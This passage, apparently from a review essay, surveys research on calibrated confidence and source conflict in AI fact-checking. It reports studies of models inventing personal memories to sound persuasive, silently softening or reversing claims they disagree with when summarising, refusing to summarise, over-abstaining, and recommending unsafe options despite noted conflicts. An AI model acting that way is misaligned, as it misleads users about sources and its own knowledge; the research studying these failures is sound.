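Band and colleagues compared their model with a version trained only to be factually accurate. Both human and simulated readers made much better calibrated forecasts from their model's text, with similar or better accuracy. With simulated readers, the benefit extended to science exams, biomedical questions and biographies, which were not part of the training.

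One of the biographies, about the racing car designer Rory Byrne, also shows how a hedge can fail. The model wrote that it was "uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland", but Byrne is South African. A reader would notice the doubt but still conclude that he was born in one of those two countries.

*LoVeC* has continued this work on long answers. *LoVeC* (2025) also uses reinforcement learning to improve the confidence that models state.

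### Rewarding the listener's decision

*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) simulated a simpler choice, whether a listener would accept or reject an answer. Mistral-7B, another small model, wrote ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions, and a second copy of it acted as the listener. Software removed the answer from each response, so the listener had to judge mainly by how confident the rest sounded.

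The researchers then ranked the outcomes. A right answer that the listener accepted and a wrong answer that it rejected tied for best. A rejected right answer was worse, and an accepted wrong answer was worst. Training made the model more likely to write the better answer in each pair. This raised the listener's AUROC from 0.54 to 0.74, while training for correctness alone raised it only to 0.58.

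Five people then judged about 80 answers from each version, leaving out questions they could answer themselves. They accepted 32 of the original model's 42 wrong answers, but only 17 of the trained model's 41 responses that weren't right. They accepted almost the same number of right answers, 30 compared with 31. The test was small, but the drop in accepted errors was statistically significant.

The training affected tone as well as hedging. When asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the trained model gave the right month with 100% confidence and added "Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues concede that people may find this irritating. A more serious worry is that details and an authoritative tone also persuade people when the answer is wrong. The researchers found that models often support their answers with invented memories, such as having seen a film in the cinema. Their ranking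 penalizes these tactics when they make a wrong answer convincing, but doesn't discourage them when the answer is right.

For graded verdicts, the bigger limitation is that the listener can only accept or reject. The listener should accept both a verdict that is 80% likely to be right and one that is 99% likely to be right, so the reward does little to make the model word them differently. Band and colleagues' reward does distinguish them, because their reader states a probability.

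### Phrases that cover a range

Band and colleagues' model expressed much of its confidence in percentages, which are easier for a simulated reader to interpret than ordinary words. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2025) treats each phrase as a distribution over probabilities, because one person may use a phrase for a range of chances and different people may read it differently.

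For example, they suggest that "maybe" could have the density $6s(1-s)$ for a probability $s$ between 0 and 1. This density peaks at 50%, but only 30% of its weight lies between 40% and 60%, and 10% lies below 20%. When they measure calibration, they spread each use of "maybe" across the whole scale in proportion to this density, instead of counting it entirely at 50%.

They tested the method on 2,662 pairs of hospital reports, using CT scans to check what radiologists had written about chest X-rays. They took the distributions from a survey of radiologists. When a report expressed low confidence that a condition was present, the condition tended to be present more often than the wording implied, and when a report expressed high confidence, less often. "Unlikely" in such a report would therefore make a claim look more firmly false than it was.

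No phrase exists for a slightly more doubtful "maybe", so the method corrects calibration by replacing some uses of one phrase with another. For example, a radiologist might replace 30% of uses of "likely" with "maybe". The method chooses which phrases to switch, and how often, to reduce calibration error as much as possible without changing the overall mix of phrases too much. Because it picks the individual cases at random, it can correct the average meaning of "likely" but can't identify which cases called for the weaker word.

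### Making the claim less specific

Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, express uncertainty by making the answer less specific instead of adding a word such as "possibly". A model that wrongly favours Los Angeles as the largest US city could reply "possibly Los Angeles". Their method would have it reply "a coastal city", which is also true of New York, the correct answer.

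The software asks the model the same question many times and groups the answers by meaning. It starts with the most common answer and adds others, closest first. If the most common date for Brexit is 2020, it adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often, because a single vague phrase can cover neighbouring years. As the set grows, a language model writes a statement to fit each version. The researchers use questions with known answers to find how large the set must be for the statements to reach a chosen accuracy.

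Jiang and colleagues designed this for answering questions, but software can also use it to judge claims. Suppose someone asks whether a bridge opened in 1931. The software prompts the model for the opening date and gets the results below, which are invented for this example. The third column shows how often statements that covered a similar share of the model's answers were right on the test questions.

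| Statement | Share of the model's answers covered | Right on test questions | Rules out 1931? | Rules out 1925? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1924 | 45% | 60% | Yes | Yes |
| It opened in the mid-1920s | 80% | 88% | Yes | No |
| It opened in the 1920s | 96% | 99% | Yes | No |
| It opened between the world wars | 100% | 99.9% | No | No |

At a standard of 99%, the model can reply, "No, it opened in the 1920s." It can call the claim about 1931 definitely false even though it doesn't know the right year. Only the first statement rules out a claim that the bridge opened in 1925, and statements like it are right just 60% of the time, so the model should call that claim nothing stronger than "probably false".

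The method's statistical guarantee covers only the average error rate on questions like the test questions, and news questions may not resemble any available test set. As with repeated answers, confirming a rate of at most 1% takes about 300 test questions without an error. If a model denies Maduro's capture every time it is asked, the software also has no other answers to add. Many claims, such as "the minister has resigned", have no useful vaguer version.

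Jiang and colleagues report that a model with 7 billion parameters beat the much larger GPT-4o, now an old model, on factual accuracy by answering less specifically. Accuracy alone is a weak test of this method, because a vague enough statement is never wrong. Readers also can't tell from "it opened in the 1920s" whether the model required 60% or 99% confidence, so the model has to state that threshold too.

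### When real readers differ from the simulated one

Training against a simulated reader can go wrong if the model learns phrases that work only on that reader. Band and colleagues reply that reading is "not a fundamentally hard task", especially when the text gives percentages. They also penalise the model for drifting too far from its earlier writing. Their results with human readers suggest that the simulated reader was good enough for trivia.

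The results for *LACIE* show a larger mismatch. After training, the share of right answers accepted fell from 76% to 55% for the simulated listener, but only from 84% to 81% for the human judges. This error was harmless because people rejected fewer right answers than the simulation predicted, but another error of this kind might do harm.

Both tests also left out what readers already know or believe. Band and colleagues told readers to ignore what they already knew, and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues excluded questions that the judges could answer. This omission matters in fact-checking because people who ask about a rumour often already half believe it, or distrust whoever is denying it.

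Readers also interpret the same word differently. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people took "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. Training against an average reader can then produce wording that suits nobody. Suppose half of all readers take "a serious possibility" to mean 20% and the other half 80%, the two extremes on Kent's board. A simulated reader that averages them would take it to mean 50%, so the model would learn to use the phrase for claims that are 50% likely. The simulation would predict a log score of −0.69, but every real reader would average −0.92 and would do better to ignore the phrase and assume even odds.

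Band and colleagues accept that calibration is always relative to a particular reader, and suggest training models to suit different groups. Ulmer and colleagues also want models to adapt to the user. In 2026, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues built a system with a stage that turns confidence figures into hedges suited to the audience.

Adapting the words to each reader conflicts with the third view. Imagine a user who distrusts chatbots and hears "95% likely to be false" as 80%. To bring this user to 95%, the model would have to claim something like 99%, which overstates its confidence. A reward based only on the reader's forecast doesn't penalize this. If the user then forwards the answer to a friend who takes numbers at face value, the friend will be too sure.

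Kent and the IPCC offer a more modest remedy that requires no guess about the reader: give both the chance that something will happen and the chance that it won't. In a note to readers, Kent explains that "unlikely" means odds of about three to one against, then adds that the event has about one chance in four of happening. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise reporting both the chance of dying and the chance of surviving, because people react differently to the two. A chatbot could likewise say that a rumour is "probably false, with about one chance in four that it is true".

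## Fifth view: report the evidence and the conflict between sources

Suppose two agencies publish death tolls of 140 and 210 for the same flood, and a user asks whether more than 200 people died. A model could reply that the claim has a 50% chance of being true. That number might be well calibrated, but it leaves out the two tolls and the reason they differ, which the user needs most. If the lower toll is a day older, the claim is probably true. If the higher toll includes missing people, the answer depends on whether the user wants to count them. The question is open only if both agencies counted the same people at the same time and got different totals.

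On the fifth view, the model should say who reports what, where the reports differ and, if possible, why. It can still give a probability or a hedge, but a user who gets only a number can't check it or tell what new evidence would change it. IPCC authors rate evidence and agreement separately from likelihood for a similar reason.

### Labels for the state of the evidence

Automated fact-checking has used verdicts of this kind for years. FEVER, a dataset from 2018, contains claims that researchers made by altering sentences from Wikipedia. *AMREx* (2024) lists FEVER's three labels as supports, refutes and not enough information. The last two separate the states that ChatGPT confused when it denied Maduro's capture. AVeriTeC has a fourth label for conflicting evidence because, as Schlichtkrull and colleagues point out, sources can legitimately disagree about how to interpret the same events.

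These labels describe the evidence someone has found, so another search can change a label even though the facts stay the same. Raters in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024) had to judge each claim by the evidence that a competing system had retrieved. For every label except "not enough evidence", they also had to copy out the text that supported their decision, which lets someone else check the decision.

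Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a system uses the two middle labels. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists 53.2% accuracy for GPT-4o with no evidence and 72.4% for InFact, a system that gives the same model stored web articles. But the middle labels together cover only about 12% of AVeriTeC's test claims, so a system could score about 88% without using either.

In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use these labels when they already have the right evidence. They gave four open models (9 to 31 billion parameters) the evidence that human annotators had collected for 300 AVeriTeC claims, mixed with passages about other claims. The models got 33 to 42 of the 45 "not enough information" claims right, but at most 7 of the 45 "conflicting" ones.

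The first result is partly due to models declining to decide. The 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 answered "not enough information" on 151 of the 300 claims, compared with 93 for the 9-billion version. The researchers also tried a procedure in which some models quote evidence for and against a claim, another model checks what each quotation establishes, and software works out the verdict, but it got none of the conflicting claims right. These models ran without step-by-step reasoning, so the leading models of late 2026 may do better.

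### Kinds of conflict and the answers they call for

A reader who is told only that sources are "conflicting" still doesn't know what to make of the disagreement. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, June 2025) sorts search results by why they differ and proposes a different style of answer for each kind.

| How the sources relate | Example | What the answer should do |
|---|---|---|
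| They agree | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer plainly, with no hint of doubt |
| They answer different versions of the question | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | Combine the answers without presenting a debate |
| They hold opposing opinions or report opposing research results | Is fasting good for people with diabetes? | Set out the positions neutrally |
| Some are out of date | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | Give the newest figure, perhaps mentioning the older ones |
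| At least one is wrong | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Ignore the wrong source |

The dataset has 458 questions, with an average of 9.2 Google results each. Two annotators labelled every question and a third reviewed it. They told complementary answers from opposing ones by asking whether one person could reasonably accept all of them at once. They found no conflict in 161 questions, complementary answers in 115, opposing positions in 115, outdated information in 62 and misinformation in only 5.

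Cattan and colleagues then gave six model setups the questions and search results with four different prompts. An ordinary prompt asked for an answer with citations. A two-step prompt had the model name the kind of conflict before answering, and a one-step prompt had it do both together. The last prompt included the correct kind of conflict. With the ordinary prompt, 59% to 68% of answers had the right style. The two-step prompt raised that share by 9 points on average, although models named the kind of conflict correctly only 53% to 65% of the time. Giving them the correct kind raised it by 24 points. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, the best of these now outdated models on the ordinary prompt.

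| Kind of conflict | Ordinary prompt | Two-step prompt | Told the correct kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary answers | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated or wrong source | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Opposing positions | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

The two-step prompt, which asks the model to look for conflict, made it much better at describing real disagreements but slightly worse at giving a plain answer when there were none. About 43 more answers had the right style on the contested questions, and about 6 fewer did on the questions where the sources agreed.

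Information about the kind of conflict helped least when a source was outdated or wrong. A model can infer from it that it should reject a source, but not which one. Choosing the source to reject is the harder problem in fact-checking, and the dataset has only five cases of misinformation, so it can't show much about how models handle it.

### Detect, classify, resolve, write

*ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns similar rules into a pipeline. It retrieves five documents for each question, and a small classifier estimates whether the documents in each of the ten possible pairs conflict. The classifier passes uncertain cases to a language model. This costs 62% less than using the language model for every pair, but lowers accuracy from 95.1% to 90.8%.

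The software then classifies each conflict as temporal, factual or a matter of opinion. If guidelines from 2010 recommend 400 units of vitamin D and guidelines from 2020 recommend 600 to 800, the conflict is temporal and the software gives priority to the newer document. For a conflict of opinion, it keeps every viewpoint and its source. For a factual conflict, it has to choose which source to rely on.

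It does this by having a language model score each document for authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the other documents. Let $p_{ij}$ be document $i$'s share of the total score on criterion $j$. With $m$ documents, the weight of that criterion is

$$w_j=\frac{1-E_j}{\sum_k(1-E_k)},\qquad E_j=\sum_i p_{ij}\log_m\frac{1}{p_{ij}}$$

If two documents score equally on relevance, $E$ is 1 and relevance gets no weight. If they score 0.9 and 0.1 on authority, $E$ is 0.47 and authority gets heavy weight. The formula favors criteria on which the documents' scores differ, whether or not those criteria indicate which document is correct. In a test on 200 factual conflicts, the method still chose the source that people judged correct 82.7% of the time, compared with 78.3% when a language model simply picked one.

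Finally, GPT-4o-mini writes an answer with its sources, notes on any conflict and a statement of confidence. The software also gives the model the same question without documents, and if the two answers differ, it uses the one based on the documents. That rule would have corrected the denial of Maduro's capture if a search had run.

On three sets of questions, the pipeline's answers were correct 66% to 71% of the time, 5 to 6 points more often than with a single prompt to find and resolve conflicts. Removing the detector lowered accuracy by 16.6 points on one set, and removing the classifier lowered it by 7.9. Removing the notes about conflict lowered it by only 1.3 points, but the transparency rating fell from 4.35 to 1.42 out of 5. A developer who looks only at accuracy therefore has little reason to keep the notes, although they are the most important part under the fifth view.

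Conflict is difficult to detect because contradictory sentences can share a topic and nearly all their words, as in "Maduro is in custody" and "Maduro is not in custody." In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) train two encoders, programs that turn text into lists of numbers. They train one to place sentences on the same topic close together, even if they contradict each other, and the other to place sentences close together only if they state the same fact. High similarity on the first measure and low similarity on the second together signal a conflict. A third score estimates whether the model can answer from memory.

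On a test of 5,000 facts, this method detected conflicts with an F1 score of 84.3, compared with 71.2 for a prompt alone. F1 accounts for both missed conflicts and false alarms. In tests of complete answers, the method also made misleading documents override the model's own knowledge less often, by 29.3 percentage points. Ye and colleagues call their method transparent, but the transparency mostly helps developers, because the three scores go into the model as additional input and the user still gets an ordinary answer.

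*Rethinking All Evidence* (2025) describes a system that gives the answering model a written account of the conflict. The model first lists the different answers it can produce from memory and condenses the retrieved documents. A smaller model then writes a report on where the answers and documents disagree. If the answering model can't reconcile them, its instructions encourage it to state the remaining uncertainty.

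The researchers also had to correct 240 of the 1,000 items they sampled from Natural Questions, mostly because the reference answers were out of date. Scored against the original answers, a system that rightly preferred the newer source would lose points.

### Counting the evidence

In July 2026, Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, proposed a system that answers, explains a disagreement or abstains, depending on the evidence. It begins with a standard formula that separates a probability from the amount of evidence behind it. For a claim that is either true or false, let $e_T$ and $e_F$ be the amounts of evidence for and against it:

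$$S=e_T+e_F+2,\qquad p=\frac{e_T+1}{S},\qquad u=\frac{2}{S}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the claim is true. It matches Laplace's rule for coin tosses. The uncertainty share, $u$, is the part of the total that no evidence supports. It starts at 1 and shrinks as evidence accumulates. The results below assume that each source adds one unit of evidence.

| Sources for | Sources against | Probability of being true | Uncertainty share |
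|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 98 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The first three rows have the same probability but need different replies. The model should say it found nothing when there are no sources, and describe the disagreement when there are twenty on each side. Under this formula, "definitely false" requires 98 units of evidence against the claim and none for it, as the last row shows. One decisive document would therefore have to count for far more than one unit to justify that label.

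The uncertainty share, $u$, doesn't measure conflict between sources. It is about as low when forty sources agree as when they split twenty to twenty, so a system that abstained only when $u$ was high would answer confidently in both cases. Hossain and colleagues solve this by combining the documents one at a time and turning some of their disagreement into uncertainty.

Suppose one document supplies 8 units of evidence that a claim is true, and another supplies 8 units that it is false. By the formula, each puts 0.8 of its weight on its own answer and leaves 0.2 uncommitted. The conflict, $K$, is the product of the two opposing weights, 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The product of the uncommitted weights, $h$, is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. With the default setting, the combined uncertainty is

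$$U=h+0.6K=0.04+0.384=0.424$$

The system answers directly if $U$ is below 0.35, explains the disagreement if $U$ is between 0.35 and 0.65, and abstains if $U$ is 0.65 or above. In this example, it would explain the disagreement. If both documents supported the claim, $K$ would be 0 and $U$ would be 0.04, so the system would answer directly. If neither document were relevant, $U$ would be 1 and the system would abstain.

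With three documents, this method is flawed because its result can depend on their order. Suppose two documents support the claim and one opposes it, with 8 units of evidence each. If the opposing document comes last, $U$ is 0.47 and the system explains the disagreement. If it comes first or second, $U$ is 0.22 and the system answers "true". Whether the user hears about the disagreement can therefore depend on the search engine's ranking.

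Hossain and colleagues tested the system on questions with ambiguous or contradictory search results. Unsupported statements appeared in 34.8% of its answers, compared with 45.3% for Corrective RAG, an existing method that checks the quality of retrieved documents. When sources conflicted, the new system explained the disagreement properly 51.2% of the time, compared with 35.2% for Corrective RAG. It also abstained more often (39.2% compared with 25.1%), which probably explains some of the improvement. But on questions without conflict, it abstained less often than Corrective RAG (5.2% compared with 12.5%), so it wasn't just more cautious overall.

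The results for other thresholds are odd. Lowering them to 0.20 and 0.50 raised abstention to 48.5% and unsupported statements to 38.2%. Raising them to 0.50 and 0.80 reduced abstention to 28.4% and unsupported statements to 32.1%. If the uncertainty score identified risky questions well, more abstention should have meant fewer unsupported statements.

### Noticing a conflict without acting on it

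A model can describe a conflict correctly and still give bad advice. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, May 2026) tested this with conversations about health, technical safety, finance and the environment. Each conversation had four turns: a general question, a more specific one, a request to reconcile the evidence and a request for a recommendation. The software retrieved new documents at every turn and kept the old ones. The researchers had made 30% of the document collection misleading, for example by adding false claims of authority.

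The main tests used four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The automated judges rated far too many answers as dangerous, so two people rated 450 pairs of responses. For each model, dangerous recommendations were almost equally common whether or not the model had acknowledged the contradiction, with a difference of at most 2.2 percentage points.

The researchers also measured how often a model made a dangerous recommendation after acknowledging the contradiction. For the Qwen2.5 family, the rate based on human ratings was 33% at 1.5 billion parameters, 54% at 7 billion, 77% at 14 billion and 91% at 32 billion. Each model acknowledged the contradiction in few cases, so the trend is more informative than the exact figures. A typical dangerous response notes the conflicting evidence, adds "however" and recommends the unsafe option.

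Permission to express uncertainty reduced dangerous recommendations by Qwen2.5-7B from 15% to 8% in the human ratings, without increasing unnecessary refusals. For Llama-3-8B, automated ratings suggested that none of the prompts helped. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the same permission raised acknowledgement of the contradiction from 43% to 92%, but dangerous recommendations fell only from 94% to 87% by the automated count. The exact rates are unreliable, but the contrast suggests that it is much easier to get a model to mention a conflict than to act on it.

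Labelling the sources and giving more weight to recent ones helped the large model even less, with a fall from 94% to 89%. The model tended to rely on recently retrieved documents even when they contained false claims of authority. Preferring newer sources is a sound rule for outdated facts, but the software needs to use the date of the information, not the date the model received the document. Even then, someone can put a recent date on an old false claim.

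These models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, also old, seemed to give almost no dangerous answers with an ordinary prompt. With a prompt to reconcile the contradictions first, the rate of dangerous answers, as scored automatically, rose to 7% for GPT-4o and 39% for GPT-4o-mini. Human raters didn't confirm a similar increase for another model, Mistral-7B, so the true effect may be much smaller.

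### When "confirmed" becomes "claimed"

The fifth view also depends on models reporting accurately what each source says. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (October 2026), Zahraei, Singh and colleagues found that aligned models, those with post-training meant to make them helpful and safe, often alter statements they disagree with. The researchers wrote 940 pairs of documents in the style of an official report on a large study. The documents in each pair were identical except that one stated a claim that models accept and the other a conflicting claim. The researchers then asked models to summarize the documents.

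A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim as written, even if the model added a separate note of disagreement. Every aligned model was less faithful to the documents it disagreed with, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The models sometimes softened "confirmed" to "claims" or "alleges". In other cases they added words such as "debunked", declined the task or reported the opposite of the document's claim.

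Larger models in the same family tended to have larger gaps. With the ordinary prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap and was faithful to 66.7% of the documents it disagreed with. On safety topics its most common failure was refusing to summarise, which at least doesn't mislead the reader about the source. Tulu-3 70B more often reversed the claim without saying so. It did this in 6.2% of summaries on safety topics after training on example answers, and in 46.9% after further training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Hedging rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%, so the further training mainly added errors that a reader couldn't see.

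Softening was the main problem with real text. Zahraei and colleagues had seven models summarize 328 social media posts containing health misinformation. With the ordinary prompt, between 37% and 46% of the summaries were unfaithful, mostly because they hedged the post's claims. Reversals almost disappeared, occurring in 2 of 4,592 responses.

Someone who holds the fourth view might approve of softening a false claim, because it may leave the reader with a more accurate belief. But a true report that contradicts a model's outdated knowledge can look just like a false one. In one session described earlier, ChatGPT cited news reports of Maduro's capture but treated them as speculation. The study didn't test true news from after a model's cutoff, but the same habit of softening claims would lead a model to treat such news as speculation.

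Telling models to be faithful improved overall results by a median of 8.8 points, but made 5 of 15 models worse. Gemma-3 12B had often reported the claim and added a separate disclaimer, which the new instruction forbade. Changing the training worked better. Rebuilding the training pairs so that the preferred answers were faithful summaries cut the gap for the researchers' own model from 21.6 to 10.7 points. A reply that says "the report states that this is confirmed, but stronger evidence refutes it" separates the source's claim from the model's verdict.

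### Copied reports

Ten websites may carry the same story because they all copied it from one news agency. Suppose a checker starts at even odds, and each independent source is four times as likely to call a claim false when it is false as when it is true. The claim is then 80% likely to be false if one source calls it false. If four independent sources do, the odds rise to 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 to 1, or 99.6%, which is enough for "definitely false". Four copies of one report still give only 80%, or "probably false".

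Models don't handle conflicts between sources well. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models contradictory facts about invented people, places and organisations, each attributed to an invented source. The models generally preferred facts from government bodies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. But when the researchers showed a social media user's statement twice, all 13 models preferred it to the government's. The repetition shifted their preference by 30 percentage points on average, although it added no new source.

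The shift was similar, at 34 points, when two different users posted the same information separately. When one copy of the information named both users, the shift was only 6 points. The models seem to respond more to how often the text appears than to how many sources support it. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", eight of the 13 models gave it less than a 10% probability, even though nothing in the prompt showed which fact was right.

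Telling models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Further training combined with a prompt about credibility worked better on Gemma-3-4B. In one comparison, it reduced the effect of repetition by 79% and kept 73% of the model's original preference between sources. Removing duplicates before the model reads the documents would be simpler, but Schuster and colleagues warn that this is difficult because real documents rarely match word for word.

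Evidence counts have the same weakness. In the example above with one document on each side, the uncertainty was 0.42, so the system explained the disagreement. If the third document is a copy of the supporting one, $U$ drops to 0.22 and the system answers "true". Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ConflictRAG's consistency score can also favour a wrong majority, though removing it lowered the accuracy of source selection by only 2.1%.

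### False balance and the weight of sources

Listing both sides can also make a refuted claim seem credible. A user who reads that "some sources report that the vaccine contains microchips, while others deny it" may think the evidence is divided. Cattan and colleagues found a milder version of this in their question about *Prison Break*. The fifth season began on 4 April 2017, but one source gave 30 May, the date of the final episode. A model replied that the season premiered on 4 April and "was released on May 30, 2017", including both dates although one was wrong. In a sample of the best model's failures, Cattan and colleagues found that it often hedged or offered several answers even where the sources agreed or the newer one settled the question.

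Defenders of the fifth view can reply that this misuses their rules, which call for a neutral summary only when the disagreement is real and for ignoring a source that is wrong. This answers the objection in principle, but the model still has to recognise which source is wrong, and telling it the kind of conflict did little to help.

Weighting sources by reliability is a more practical reply. EvidentialRAG treats all sources as equally reliable, and Hossain and colleagues suggest accounting for credibility in future work. The standard way to do this in the theory behind their method is to multiply a document's support by its reliability and move the rest to uncertainty. If the document opposing the claim in the earlier example is an anonymous post with a reliability of 0.25, its weight on "false" falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The combined uncertainty then drops from 0.42 to 0.26, so the system answers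 "true" instead of presenting an even dispute.

Someone must still choose the weights. Ranking governments above individuals works for many facts, but it would favour an official denial over a witness's accurate account of police violence. Schuster and colleagues argue that no ranking suits every context, and note that powerful institutions can drown out people who know more. They mention a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* on atomic submarines. A ranking that always put newspapers above individuals would wrongly place *Pravda* above Oppenheimer.

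The model can reduce this problem by explaining, along with its verdict, why it gave some sources more weight than others. For example, it could say, "This claim is probably false. It comes from one anonymous post, which six websites copied. Two reporters who interviewed different officials found no support for it." A reader who distrusts those officials can then give their denials less weight.

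## Can a model tell several degrees of falsity apart?

A model can report degrees of falsity only if something inside it differs between claims its knowledge refutes, claims that look unlikely and claims it knows nothing about. Kadavath and colleagues found early evidence of such a signal in 2022. They measured P(True), the probability that a large model gives to its own answer being true, and found that it partly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Those models are out of date, but the method still works. In *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), P(True) detected models' failures with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.84 across eight settings.

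### Confidence that affects behaviour

A number that researchers extract from a model may not affect what the model does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this in four phases with 1,000 hard factual questions, each with four options. Their main results are for GPT-4o, and their experiments on activations used the open model Gemma 3 27B, both of which are now old.

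In the first phase, GPT-4o had to answer and got 63.7% of the questions right. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to its chosen option and corrected this for overconfidence using a separate set of questions. The corrected probabilities had a calibration error of 0.046 and an AUROC of 0.90. The format probably helped, because some options were easy to dismiss, such as "Golden Gate" for a question about who won an engineering award in 2010.

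The second phase added an option to abstain, which GPT-4o took 56.6% of the time. It abstained more often on questions where its earlier confidence was low, and a ten-point drop in confidence raised the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of the question's difficulty or wording.

Even so, GPT-4o used its confidence poorly when choosing which questions to answer. Its accuracy on those questions rose only to 69.1%. An AUROC of 0.90 implies that about 94% of its answers would have been right if it had answered the same number of questions but chosen the ones with the highest confidence, assuming that the scores for right and wrong answers each follow a bell curve. The prompt included a false warning that some questions might have no correct option, which may have led GPT-4o to abstain for reasons that had little to do with confidence.

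In the third phase, the researchers changed Gemma's confidence directly. They averaged its activations over 25 questions where it strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining, and subtracted the average over 25 where the preference was weak. Adding this difference to the activations on 500 other questions cut abstention from 28.2% to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised abstention to 66.5%.

This is evidence of a causal link, but it is weaker than it looks because the researchers built the direction from the difference between answering and abstaining. Pushing along it should therefore change abstention almost by definition. A direction taken from the first phase, when the model couldn't abstain, would be a harder test.

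In the fourth phase, the researchers told models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold. GPT-4o responded about as strongly to the threshold as to its own confidence, unlike the small models that Moon tested. But it was too cautious: when it was 80% confident, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, yet it was already abstaining half the time at a threshold of 46%. Gemma hardly abstained until the researchers tried 20 rewordings of the prompt and kept the one that worked best.

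The most important result for graded verdicts is that Gemma's confidence influenced whether it answered but was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. Its activations just before answering predicted both its output probabilities and the confidence it stated in words. Those two measures agreed only loosely, so the activations held more information about confidence than either measure did alone. But the activations separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59, about the same as the 0.62 for the output probabilities.

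A model that can tell degrees of certainty apart must also choose the right words to express them. Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, gave eight open models short stories in which, for example, someone hides a toy in one of three boxes. If the story rules out two boxes, the toy "has to" be in the third. If it rules out only one, the toy "may" be in either of the others. Models with 70 to 72 billion parameters chose the right word 80% to 95% of the time, and models with 7 or 8 billion only 51% to 72%, where guessing would get 50%. The models made more mistakes when "may" was right, so they tended to overstate the evidence. Because the stories contained all the evidence, the test measures word choice and doesn't show what the models' internal states contain. It also covers only two levels of certainty.

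### What the models of 2026 can separate

Yona and colleagues report an AUROC range of 0.70 to 0.85 for models of the GPT-4 generation on factual questions. Much newer models score in about the same range. *EarthRecord* (2026) used satellite images to ask models about changes in land, and recorded a confidence with each answer.

| Model | AUROC | Share of answers with confidence of 0.9 or more | Accuracy of those answers | Accuracy when confidence was below 0.7 |
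|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.85 | 36.5% | 99.5% | 67.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.84 | 4.8% | 100% | 77.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.79 | 1.9% | 100% | 79.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.78 | 45.4% | 98.9% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.67 | 89.1% | 84.9% | Almost no such answers |

For "definitely false" verdicts, how a model uses high confidence matters more than its AUROC. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 have almost the same AUROC, but Astra gave high confidence to nearly half its answers and Opus to only one in fifty. Astra's high-confidence answers were wrong 1.1% of the time, which narrowly misses the 1-in-100 standard, while Terra's met it. Astra and Terra were both wrong far more often when their confidence was low, so on this task their confidence can support at least two grades of verdict.

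Satellite questions give the model much of the evidence, so answering them is more like checking a claim against documents than recalling a fact. Medical exam questions require more recall. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) tested six models that return a probability for the option they choose. Their AUROC ranged from 0.78 to 0.90. Among answers with a probability of at least 0.90, the best model was wrong 1.7% of the time and the worst 10.8%. A higher cut-off might bring the best model's error rate under 1%, but it would also leave fewer definite verdicts.

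The signal also varies by subject. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) covers 33 models on a broad multiple-choice exam. On factual questions, GPT-5.4 had an AUROC of 0.78 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 0.77. GPT-5.4's AUROC ranged from 0.54, barely above chance, to 0.82 across different kinds of question. A cut-off for "definitely false" that works in one subject may therefore fail in another.

Some results look much better, such as GPT-5's AUROC of 0.92 in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), but that score depends on about six wrong answers out of 108. GPT-5.5 made no errors on the same questions, so its AUROC is undefined. Researchers need harder tests to measure how well better models recognise their own mistakes.

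Strong models often sound sure when they get hard questions wrong. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) collected 167 wrong answers with a stated confidence from six companies' models. The confidence was about 80% or higher in 120 of them and below 50% in only 15. On the version of the test without buried evidence, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers a confidence of 90% or more. Its confidence in these answers averaged 98.5%, but only 83% of them were right.

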